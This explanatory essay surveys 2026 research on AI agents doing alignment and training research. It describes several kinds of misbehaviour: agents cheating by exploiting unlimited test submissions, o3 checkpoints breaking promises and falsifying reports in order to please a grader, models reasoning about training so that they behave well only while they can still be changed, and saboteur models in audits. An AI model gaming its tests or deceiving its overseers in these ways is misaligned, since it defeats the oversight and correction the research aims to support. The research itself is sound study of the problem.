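On its own, the agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had almost always spotted the sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it summarised and averaged thousands of them. The harmless versions also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide, so they conclude only that their audit would catch a model that sabotages openly.

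## What happened when AI agents did training research?

In two experiments that researchers at Anthropic ran in 2026, AI agents working on training problems beat the human comparison, and many of their gains held up on new tests. However, one of their methods made no measurable difference to Anthropic's own model. These results bear on whether agents are much better suited to interpretability than to training research. If they are, agents given a training problem should stall, or raise a benchmark score without changing how the model behaves elsewhere.

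### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may eventually have to train AI systems that know more than they do, and some of the example answers people provide will then be wrong. *Weak-to-strong supervision* is a small-scale version of this problem. A weak model labels the training examples, a stronger model learns from those labels, and researchers measure how much the stronger model outperforms the weak one.

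In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported what Anthropic's nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents achieved on this problem. The teacher was an open model with about half a billion weights, and the student had about four billion. The student had to learn which of two chatbot replies was better. Its score was the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

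The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it trains on the correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% has recovered 5 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.25. A student that reaches 79% has a PGR of 0.95, so it learned almost as much from the teacher's labels as it would have from the correct ones.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, such as training only on the labels the teacher was most confident about. Their best PGR was 0.23. The nine agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

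The agents could see the PGR of the predictions they submitted, but not the correct labels. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score. They also did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing. When agents could choose their own steps, they tended to try a quick experiment first and commit to a full training run only if the idea's premise held.

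The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 overstates the difference in skill. The humans adapted existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had many more working hours. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, which, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, in effect made the test set a development set. Some agents used the unlimited submissions to cheat, and the researchers disqualified those entries. The researchers had to try the methods on new data to find out how much of the improvement was real.

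### A method that corrects the teacher

One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, treats each of the teacher's labels as evidence that may be wrong. Before any training, it prompts the student to pick the better of two replies, A and B, using several wordings of the question and both orders of the replies. The student's answers give a starting probability that A is better.

The method then estimates how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of example. For instance, the teacher may make more mistakes when its confidence is low or when the student's preference changes with the wording. This estimate doesn't require correct labels, because the method looks for the error rates that best explain the teacher's labels. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the two sources.

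Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the student gives reply A a 30% chance of being better, and the teacher says A. On examples like this one, the teacher says A 70% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when B is better. The probability that A is better is then

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.21 / 0.49 ≈ 0.43.

The teacher's vote raises the probability from 30% to 43%, but the corrected label still leans towards B. The method trains the student on corrected labels like this one, then uses the improved student to estimate the teacher's reliability again, and does this twice.

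A person who knows some statistics can follow every step of the agents' methods. Wen and colleagues report that they understood and verified these methods in far less time than they would have needed to invent them, but they expect agents rewarded only for results to produce ideas that are harder to verify.

### Did the methods work elsewhere?

Wen and colleagues applied two of the best methods from the chat task to mathematics and programming, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They could adjust the methods' settings but not their components. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The programming score is still about double what the humans had achieved. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on programming. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were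 much less accurate for code.

The mathematics result is good evidence that the best method did more than fit the chat test set. But the mixed results on code show that a method can depend on the particular models and data an agent used to develop it.

The researchers also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat replies were more helpful. The best version improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method needs the untrained model to have informative preferences, and on this data they were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers had asked the model to answer with only A or B, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have produced a stronger signal. This one attempt can't establish that such methods fail on production models, but it does show that an agent's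 large gain on small models may not carry over without further research.

### Training away ten failures

Weak-to-strong supervision is a stand-in for a future problem, but other researchers have given agents problems that current models already have. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias through further training. In August, Chen and colleagues reported a larger experiment in which agents worked on ten failures, one at a time, in open models with two to seven billion weights.

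Before the search began, four Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents surveyed earlier research on the failure. Five research agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel, each repeating the same loop:

1. The agent reads the survey, its team's results so far and any new papers it finds, then picks a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method and why it might work. It can't change this paper after seeing the result.
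3. A monitor, which also runs on Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data, or that train on answers from the agent or from any larger model.
4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program tests the trained model, and the agent shares the score with its team.

The search went on for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising. Most teams tried between 150 and 220 methods. Without the ban on copying from a better model, an agent could have made a small model safer just by having it imitate Claude. In 74% of the methods, the training data included answers that the small model had written.

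The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

If a model scores 0.60 before training and 0.90 afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, the method has closed 0.30/0.40 = 75% of the gap.

For each failure, the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each benchmark. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Suppose one method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, while another closes 50% on all three. The first method has the higher ordinary average, 60% to 50%, but its geometric mean is zero, while the second method's is 50%. An agent therefore can't get a good score by fixing only a narrow version of the failure.

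The table shows the best result for each failure, along with the best idea from the human researchers who worked on seven of them.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed, agents | Gap closed, best human idea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% | 15% |
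| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | – |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 23% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | – |
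| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% | 12% |

A method can improve a lot on one benchmark and still have a low overall result. The best sycophancy method closed 26% of the gap overall, but it closed 67.7% on a test of how the model gives feedback and 33.3% on a test of social sycophancy. It must therefore have closed less than 10% on the third benchmark.

These figures appear in the first version of Chen and colleagues' paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. In the later version, they dropped "reliably" from the title and limited it to "well-characterized" failures, meaning problems that people have already defined and can measure. They also changed "preserving" the models' general abilities to "largely preserving" them.

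### What the capability check missed

The second change was needed because a model that refuses every request is safe from jailbreaks but useless. The researchers tested every trained model on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions. They rejected a method if its model's 95% confidence interval on any test was entirely below the original model's.

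The check used so few questions that the intervals are wide, and a score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before the check rejected a method. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following precise instructions, and for five of the failures the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The reward-hacking winner, which has the best safety score in the table, also lost 10 points on mathematics. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged.

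Larger tests would fix this at modest expense. They might also lower some of the safety scores, since several of the winners would probably have failed a stricter check.

### Did behaviour improve outside the benchmarks?

Each failure had its own held-out benchmark. The one for prompt injection had the model use tools, which none of the visible tests did. Some held-out benchmarks were closer to the visible tests. For example, the one for power-seeking used new games from a benchmark the agents were already optimising for. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods also kept their advantage when the researchers used them to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

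The broader evidence comes from Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, trying to provoke the failure, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. In these experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran the conversations and judged them. The researchers used the hidden benchmarks to pick a winner from the leading methods, but neither they nor the agents used Petri to choose among methods, so its scores are a cleaner test. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. In three-turn conversations, the average rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection and from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception. The deception rating is still bad, even though the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks.

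Chen and colleagues also audited weaker methods from the same two searches. The middle-ranked deception method scored 5.4 in the audit, about the same as the winner, and the middle-ranked prompt injection method scored 2.5. So most of the improvement in open-ended behaviour had come by the middle of the ranking, and the methods above it mainly scored better on the benchmarks. The researchers audited only four methods per failure, so they can't tell whether the benchmarks had stopped measuring anything further or these small models were already about as safe as they could become. The worst-ranked deception method made the model slightly worse than no training (8.1), even though its benchmark score had gone up.

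The results depended on having several benchmarks. When a team worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there, but widened the gap by 11.9% on a second benchmark and closed only 2.0% of it on a third. The researchers repeated this on jailbreaks with three larger teams, each trying to improve its score on a different benchmark. On tests the teams hadn't seen, the average change was close to zero for all three. So agents can do what the sceptical claim predicts and raise a score without improving behaviour elsewhere. This mostly didn't happen in the main experiment, because people had chosen a varied set of tests.

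Nobody tested whether the experiment's improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer might well do afterwards. Benchmarks and simulated conversations are also only proxies for how a model will behave in real use.

### Agents against 28 researchers

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 participants with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety. Each had published on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours to write down a training method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The researchers implemented each idea and used it to train the model three times. The agents' best method scored higher on all seven failures, and a team of agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea.

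The agents were also inexpensive. Running the model cost about $4 an hour for each agent, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting graphics processors, compared with up to $1,200 for each human idea.

But the humans submitted one design without seeing a score and couldn't revise it, while a typical team of agents made about 150 attempts and saw the result of each. The scoring rule makes this disadvantage worse, because an idea that fails to improve even one benchmark gets zero, however well it works on the others. Every human idea scored zero on reward hacking and social bias, and a researcher who saw that result would know what to fix. For this reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They add that researchers at leading companies might have had stronger ideas and more time and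 resources to develop them.

The agents' figure is also the highest of about 150 noisy measurements, so part of it is luck. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with a random error of 3 points (one standard deviation), the top score would be about 8 points too high. An error of that size could explain part of the agents' 26% to 12% lead on sycophancy, but not their 67% to 10% lead on jailbreaks. The closest case is deception, where Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several separate runs, so the 82% in the table wasn't a single lucky search. The average human idea closed 20%.

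The best human and agent ideas for reducing deception were surprisingly similar. Both train the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives when asked neutrally. This training can also teach a model to contradict whatever the user says. The agent's method guards against this with pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement in them is true, so the model has to respond to the statement's truth. The human idea also has safeguards, including examples where the pressure pushes the model towards the truth. In this case, the agents' lead seems to have come from refining an idea that experts would also have had.

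Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents either. In 30 runs where the agents had to implement one of the human proposals first, they did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Human ideas may still have been necessary, since all the agents read the published literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals built on a technique that other researchers had published in 2023.

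### All ten problems at once

Fixing one failure can make another worse, so Chen and colleagues also had agents work on ten safety problems together. They used two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion weights, and scored every attempt with a Petri audit. Fixing one problem rarely made another worse, and over a week the average rating across all ten fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger one.

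Safety traded off against helpfulness. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring method had more than twice the winner's score and did better on nine of the ten problems, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse more harmless requests. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections. The agents could find the safest model within a limit on refusals, but the researchers set that limit, and a looser one would have produced a different winner.

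### A test on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8

The experiment closest to what an AI company does in practice used the same approach. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores slightly below Opus 4.8 on a general index of ability, tried to train away the failures in an early version of Opus 4.8. This version had received some training on alignment-related data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. To keep each attempt short, the researchers fixed the training method and let the agent create only the training data.

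In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 datasets. The best had about 2,400 examples, which the agent built from simple templates and public data. By comparison, Tülu 3, an open model, was trained on roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training on the agent's best dataset closed 65% of the safety gap on the Petri audit. Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released Opus 4.8, closed 72%.

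The 65% is the best result from more than 50 attempts, and the agent optimised for the same kind of audit that produced it. Anthropic's alignment training also has to cover many situations outside the ten failures, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples can achieve nine tenths of what that training achieves. Chen and colleagues say the result doesn't apply to alignment overall. The researchers did guard against two obvious shortcuts by rejecting datasets that made the model refuse more harmless requests or show more signs of noticing that it was being audited.

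Even so, this went much better than the earlier attempt to carry a method over to Claude Sonnet 4. One likely reason is that the agent searched directly on the model the researchers wanted to improve, so the method didn't have to transfer from a small model to a large one. Each attempt takes more compute this way, but it avoids the problem that limited the April results.

### Interpretability tools inside the training methods

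Several of the agents' methods used interpretability techniques. In the April experiment, Anthropic suggested interpretability tools to one agent as a starting point. One method, which scored 0.93, first uses a probe to search the student's internal activity for a direction that indicates which reply is better and gives a consistent answer when the two replies swap places. This step needs no correct labels. The method then gives more weight to training examples on which the probe and the weak teacher agree. Another method, which scored 0.75, trains a probe to predict the teacher's labels from the student's internal activity. It favours examples where the prediction matches the teacher's label, on the assumption that those labels fit something the student already represents.

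In the August experiment, 24% of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed included steering. For jailbreaks, agents also edited the direction inside the model that controls whether it refuses a request. Earlier interpretability research had identified this direction.

A further test on sycophancy gives some idea of how much steering contributed. Chen and colleagues repeated the search with restrictions on what the agents could change:

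| What the agents could use | Best gap closed |
| --- | --- |
| Imitation of example answers, with unaltered public data | 6.0% |
| Imitation of example answers, with any data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Anything | 26.4% |

Imitation trains the model to reproduce particular answers, while self-distillation trains it to match the full set of probabilities that a frozen copy of itself gives to possible next words. Self-distillation made the largest difference. Most of the remaining improvement, from 18.7% to 26.4%, seems to have come from steering, which 74% of the unrestricted methods used. The winning method steers the frozen copy away from sycophancy so it gives better answers, then trains the original model to give those answers without steering.

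Chen and colleagues conclude from this test that the training objective matters more than the data. "Training objective" here means the mathematical formula that training minimises, which is part of the method, rather than the goal that developers want the model to have. Their conclusion may depend on the model. The test used one small model, with one search per condition, whereas new data alone was enough to improve the early Opus 4.8 by a large amount.

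Steering worked here, but in AuditBench, steering models towards honesty produced false confessions. In training, nobody has to interpret what the steered model says about itself. An agent can judge a direction by whether the examples it produces raise benchmark scores, and try another if they don't. The agents didn't need to explain the circuit that makes a model sycophantic, or prove that the direction represented only sycophancy.

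This makes it harder to treat the two lines of research as competitors. Faster interpretability research would give agents more directions and probes to try in training, and interpretability researchers can use training scores as another way to test whether a tool is useful. But only a minority of the August methods used interpretability, and Chen and colleagues measured its contribution for only one failure.

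### Which job did the agents do?

The agents did the last of the three jobs in training-objective research, which is finding a training method for a target that somebody else has chosen and expressed. The correct labels defined the target in the April experiment, and benchmarks defined it in the August one. People first read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark to make sure that it measured the right behaviour. They also decided how much loss of ability and how many extra refusals to accept.

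The agents helped express the target by writing templates and building datasets that showed the model how to behave. But the benchmarks already defined what counted as better behaviour, so an agent would learn from its score if its data expressed the wrong target.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, makes a similar distinction between experiments that serve a given aim and deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. Researchers now usually do both together, and designing the measurements is often the hardest part of an experiment. He still groups measurement design with the conceptual work, because he can easily imagine agents automating the rest of empirical research without it. His third category, making a particular AI system more aligned, best describes the Opus 4.8 test.

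The evidence therefore contradicts the claim that all training research has to wait for better AI. Agents can already search for methods faster and at lower cost than people, and the methods they find often work outside the tests used to guide the search. The evidence also supports the idea behind the claim, that agents do well where they can check their results, since both experiments used scored problems.

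The agents also had quick feedback. With 30 minutes of training per method, a team could make 150 attempts in two days. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures will appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. If each attempt took three days, a team of five agents on five machines would need three months to make 150 attempts. Progress on such failures could fall behind progress in making models more capable, where feedback is easier to get. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict which methods will work, so that agents spend the long runs on the most promising ones.

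## Which parts of objective design have no score to climb?

In the training experiments, people chose the target and decided what would count as reaching it. These two decisions gave the agents a score to raise, but have no score of their own. Chen and colleagues also left out hard-to-supervise tasks, such as finding information that a model encodes but doesn't output.

### Two targets and two tests

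Suppose one developer trains a model to defer to its operators, meaning the people and companies that deploy it, and another trains a model to use its own ethical judgement. Each developer writes a test. The deference test gives a point when the model follows a lawful instruction it has objected to. The judgement test gives a point when the model refuses an instruction that a panel of ethicists considers wrong. With invented scores, the results might be:

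| | Deference test | Judgement test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model trained to defer | 95 | 60 |
| Model trained to use its own judgement | 55 | 90 |

An agent could work on raising either score, but neither helps anyone decide which model to build. Combining the tests doesn't help either. If the deference test has weight *w* and the judgement test has weight 1 − *w*, the deferring model wins when

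95*w* + 60(1 − *w*) > 55*w* + 90(1 − *w*),

which is true when *w* is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Someone has to pick *w*, and that is the original choice between the two targets in another form.

The developers could count mistakes instead. Suppose a model and its operators disagree 1,000 times, and the operators are right in 700 of those cases. A model that always defers makes 300 mistakes, and one that always overrides the operators makes 700. But if obeying a bad instruction does three times as much harm as wrongly refusing a good one, the deferring model does more harm (900 units to 700). To use this count, people would have to agree on who was right each time and on how to compare the harms. The number of cases in which the operators are right would also change as models' judgement improved.

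Whether a related property, corrigibility, helps a trainer also depends on the circumstances. In *Training for Alignment*, an economic theory paper, Gao and Wolitzky (2026) model someone who trains an agent with biased preferences. The trainer picks some situations and prescribes what the agent should do in them. The agent obeys in those situations. Elsewhere, it acts on whatever bias it has after training. Gao and Wolitzky call an agent corrigible if training changes its preferences easily. Corrigibility helps the trainer if the possible biases are known and include full alignment, but otherwise it can do harm. A test could measure a model's corrigibility, but the trainer would still need to know which biases are possible to tell whether a high score was desirable.

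In the same theory, the best training usually prescribes more extreme actions than the trainer wants, because this shifts the agent's behaviour more in situations that training didn't cover. The best training method would therefore score poorly on a benchmark made up only of the trained situations.

In a strategy for alignment research, David Africa writes that AI can suggest ways to formalise a concern but can't yet replace human judgement about whether a formalisation captures it. In the example above, an agent could easily propose ten definitions of deference, but a person would still have to notice that one of them gives a perfect score to a model that helps an operator defraud customers.

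### Why an agreed target is still slow to test

Even if everyone agreed that a model should be honest with its operators, it would take a long time to learn whether a particular objective had made it honest.

Some failures are too rare to measure easily. If a model tells a serious lie in one of every 10,000 conversations, researchers need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one. Comparing two objectives takes far more conversations. If the second objective halves the rate to one in 20,000, researchers need roughly 470,000 conversations with each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They also need a reliable way to recognise the lies.

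Comparing training objectives fairly requires training a separate model on each one. Researchers can save computing power by stopping early or using small models, but an objective's side effects may appear only late in a long run.

A model can also learn the wrong lesson without any test revealing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. Nobody could tell the difference until the coin was somewhere else. Researchers can add a test for each difference they think of, but a future model will face situations that nobody has thought of. According to *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research's first priority is now to understand how training produces scheming. Evaluations come second because researchers can't use them to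 learn what the next generation of models will do.

Later training can undo the gains from an objective. A developer might train a model to be honest and then spend months rewarding it for working code. If the code rewards happen to favour overconfident reports, the model may become less honest even though no one changed the honesty objective. Developers therefore have to test the objective after all the training, when it is hard to tell which stage caused the result.

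Finally, models sometimes recognise tests. When Højmark and colleagues stated a grader's preference in the prompt, some models treated it as a trap and chose the answer they thought an evaluator wanted. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a related behaviour. In an ordinary set of evaluations, the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, that its actions might become training data and make similar actions more likely later. In the paper's examples, it seemed to be protecting goals its developer would approve of. A model with worse goals could use the same reasoning to behave well only while training could still change it.

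### Does a model follow its grader or its developers?

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to measure one of these hidden effects. During reinforcement learning, a model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to work out what the automated grader rewards and do that. They call the second outcome *reward-seeking*. The two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

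To separate them, the researchers changed what a model believes about its grader:

1. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and the developer's leadership prefers the opposite.
2. They trained a copy of the model on these documents.
3. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
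4. They gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour.

If *R* is how often a copy does something, then

gap = *R*(grader wants it, leadership doesn't) − *R*(leadership wants it, grader doesn't).

A positive gap means the model follows the grader over the other party. The documents have to describe both parties because, when they described only one, models assumed the other agreed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured a coding style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too.

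The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and leadership, respectively. It usually identified whom each model was trained to please. The exception was the user-pleasing model, which slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks, possibly because it had learned its role least well.

They then applied it to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its coding task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

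| Stage of the run | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. The average gap on harmless choices of coding style also grew during the run whenever the grader was one of the two parties, but changed little otherwise. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two.

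These results show why testing an objective early can mislead. A researcher who examined only the early version would have found a small gap and might have approved the objective. The method also gives developers a number for comparing objectives without waiting for a failure in deployment. But it requires a lot of extra training. The coding-style tests needed 144 retrained copies of the model, 36 at each of four stages.

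The evidence comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues revised the documents and the training procedure extensively before they got reliable results, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't work. They also worry that more capable models will detect implanted beliefs. The measurement is relative to the parties named in the documents, so a model might give more weight to something the researchers left out, such as a written set of principles.

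The gap also can't be used to decide which target is better. In the promise test, the deferring model from the earlier example should break its promise when leadership wants the task finished, which gives a negative gap. The other model, which uses its own judgement, should keep its promise in both conditions if it gives weight to promises, which gives a gap near zero. Each model's developers would count their own result as a success and the other as a failure.

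### Why unrewarded traits spread

Højmark and colleagues measured how a trait changed during training but not what caused the change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers aim to replace arguments about these pressures with measurements, so that developers can change the pressure responsible for a trait. They tested the framework on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

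An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to explain why variety might have this effect. Suppose a model reasons about its reward with probability *p* in some environment. Let *S* be its average reward when it does so, and *L* its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that environment. Then

expected reward = *pS* + (1 − *p*)*L*.

Training raises *p* as long as *S* is greater than *L*. But *L* also rises with practice, and if it catches up with *S*, training stops favouring reward-seeking. Suppose the developer spreads the same training over 100 environments. If reward-seeking carries over between environments and local skills don't, each local skill gets a hundredth of the practice, while reward-seeking benefits from all of it, so the local skills take much longer to catch up. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the environments have to be for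 it to become dominant.

The essay calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic, including that every attempt at a task is either reward-seeking or not, and that the two kinds of skill develop separately. It proposes testing them in simple language models where researchers can set or measure each quantity. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic carries over too, not just reward-seeking. Varied training should therefore also favour useful general skills.

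If the prediction holds, developers' standard remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson, more varied training, may not work on a capable reward-seeker. Varied training works for the coin-collecting agent because a level with the coin on the left penalises running right. A capable reward-seeker would work out what the grader rewards in each new environment and collect the reward there too.

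A separate group at Cambridge has worked out how a trait can spread when nothing rewards it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that reinforcement learning follows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that researchers can score from the model's outputs,

change in the trait's average = Cov(*ω*, *s*).

Here *s* is how much of the trait an output shows, and *ω* is the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to become more likely.

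Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of four answers to a question. Two are correct, and one of those also flatters the user. Training multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.5 and halves that of each wrong one. The flattering answer's probability rises from 25% to 37.5%, although the reward depended only on correctness. If the flattering answer had been wrong, its probability would have fallen to 12.5%.

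Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model with half a billion weights, which they rewarded for correct answers to multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a user's hint that was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training condition. The equation closely tracked changes in how much wrong hints influenced the model's answers. But calculating *ω* requires the probabilities from both before and after a training step, so in this form the equation accounts for a change that has already happened. Predicting the change would require knowing in advance which outputs the training will make more likely.

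Both approaches could help researchers judge an objective sooner, because they could watch a trait change during training instead of waiting for it to cause a failure. Researchers would still have to decide which traits to track and how to score them. If nobody thinks to score flattery, the equation can't detect it. And if a model becomes more willing to override its operators, the developers of the two models in the earlier example would disagree about whether to intervene.

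### Three types of alignment work

Cotton-Barratt distinguishes empirical research (running experiments), conceptual research (deciding what to aim for) and direct work (aligning a particular system) by what it would take to automate each.

For sycophancy, deciding whether a model should reassure a user about an irreversible decision is conceptual work. Finding which kinds of training data reduce sycophancy is empirical work. Applying the result to a model before release, or checking its training data for examples that reward flattery, is direct work. Cotton-Barratt compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering.

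Designing benchmarks counts as conceptual research in this scheme. Agents need much the same skills for the rest of empirical research as for making AI more capable. Conceptual work is harder to automate because it lacks a verifiable sign of progress. An agent can compare two training methods by their scores on a sycophancy benchmark, but it has no such score for comparing two sycophancy benchmarks. It could, for example, check which one better predicts users' complaints, but someone would still have to decide whether complaints were the right thing to predict.

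A commenter on Carlsmith's essay makes a similar point about the field as a whole. Research on making AI more capable ultimately has an external measure, such as revenue or how many chips the economy produces, whereas judgements about alignment ultimately depend on people, who can be wrong. This slightly overstates how well capability research can be measured, since revenue is a crude proxy. But a company will usually find out if its product fails, and it may not find out if its model has a subtly wrong target.

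Only some direct work has a score to climb. Agents can already do parts of it, such as building training data against a fixed audit. At the other extreme, Cotton-Barratt imagines an AI system that examines each proposed change to itself and accepts those it thinks would make it more aligned. For this to be safe, the system would already have to be fairly well aligned and honest with itself. It would make conceptual judgements throughout its training, with no outside score to correct it.

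### Does interpretability have the same unscored core?

Interpretability researchers also have to choose what to look for, and that choice has no score. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by the research organisation Transluce to build an AI system that answers questions about another model, such as whether that model has an objective it wouldn't admit to. The system would learn from a large collection of experiments on the model and from oversight tasks with verified answers. When people ask a new question, the system would first have to help them turn it into something an experiment can test.

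That step involves the same kind of judgement as choosing a benchmark. A researcher might define a hidden objective as a goal that the model pursues when it thinks nobody is watching and denies when someone asks. A program could then check whether the evidence fits the definition. But a model that pursued a harmful goal it couldn't report wouldn't be denying anything, so that goal wouldn't fit the definition.

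Researchers also disagree about what counts as an explanation. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises Cammarata's argument that networks mostly don't pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Cammarata judged that about 90% of the neurons he examined in one model had a single main job. He also reinterpreted a neuron that responds to both dogs and cars, which earlier researchers had taken as an example of this packing. Two researchers could agree on every image that activates this neuron and still disagree about whether it does one job or two. Researchers can use an automatic score to test either description once someone has written it, but the score doesn't determine how broad a job can be before it counts as two.

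The claim is still right that the hardest part of objective design is harder to score than the hardest part of interpretability. Whether a model has a hidden objective is a question of fact, even when nobody can currently answer it, and researchers can practise on models in which they have planted one. They can't plant a known answer to whether a model should defer or use its own judgement, because that depends partly on what people value.

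Interpretability research can't always avoid choosing a target for the model's behavior. Suppose an auditor finds a circuit that makes a model refuse its operator's instructions on ethical grounds. The circuit is a defect if the model was trained to defer to its operator, but evidence that training worked if the model was trained to act on its own ethical judgment. The auditor can describe what the circuit does without choosing between these targets, but has to choose one to say whether the model passed the audit.

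### Could conceptual work become checkable?

Researchers may still be able to create the missing scores. Cotton-Barratt suggests building benchmarks for conceptual research and getting more information out of existing conceptual work. Researchers could, for instance, give an agent old research proposals with the outcomes removed and ask which ones led to useful results. Carlsmith expects a lot of effort to go into evaluating work that is hard to grade, because the same problem holds back other valuable kinds of automation. He also warns that the solutions may come too late if AI first speeds up research on AI capabilities.

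If a benchmark of research judgement uses experts' ratings as its answer key, an agent that matched those ratings would have learned the experts' taste, including their mistakes. It would lose points for being right when the experts were wrong.

Forecasts avoid this problem because researchers can score them against later results. Suppose an agent gives an 80% chance that a model trained to defer on coding tasks will also obey an operator who asks it to mislead customers. Researchers then train the model and test it. The Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The penalty is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the model obeys and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it refuses. Over a few hundred such questions, researchers could learn which agents predict well how training generalises, without judging anyone's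 arguments.

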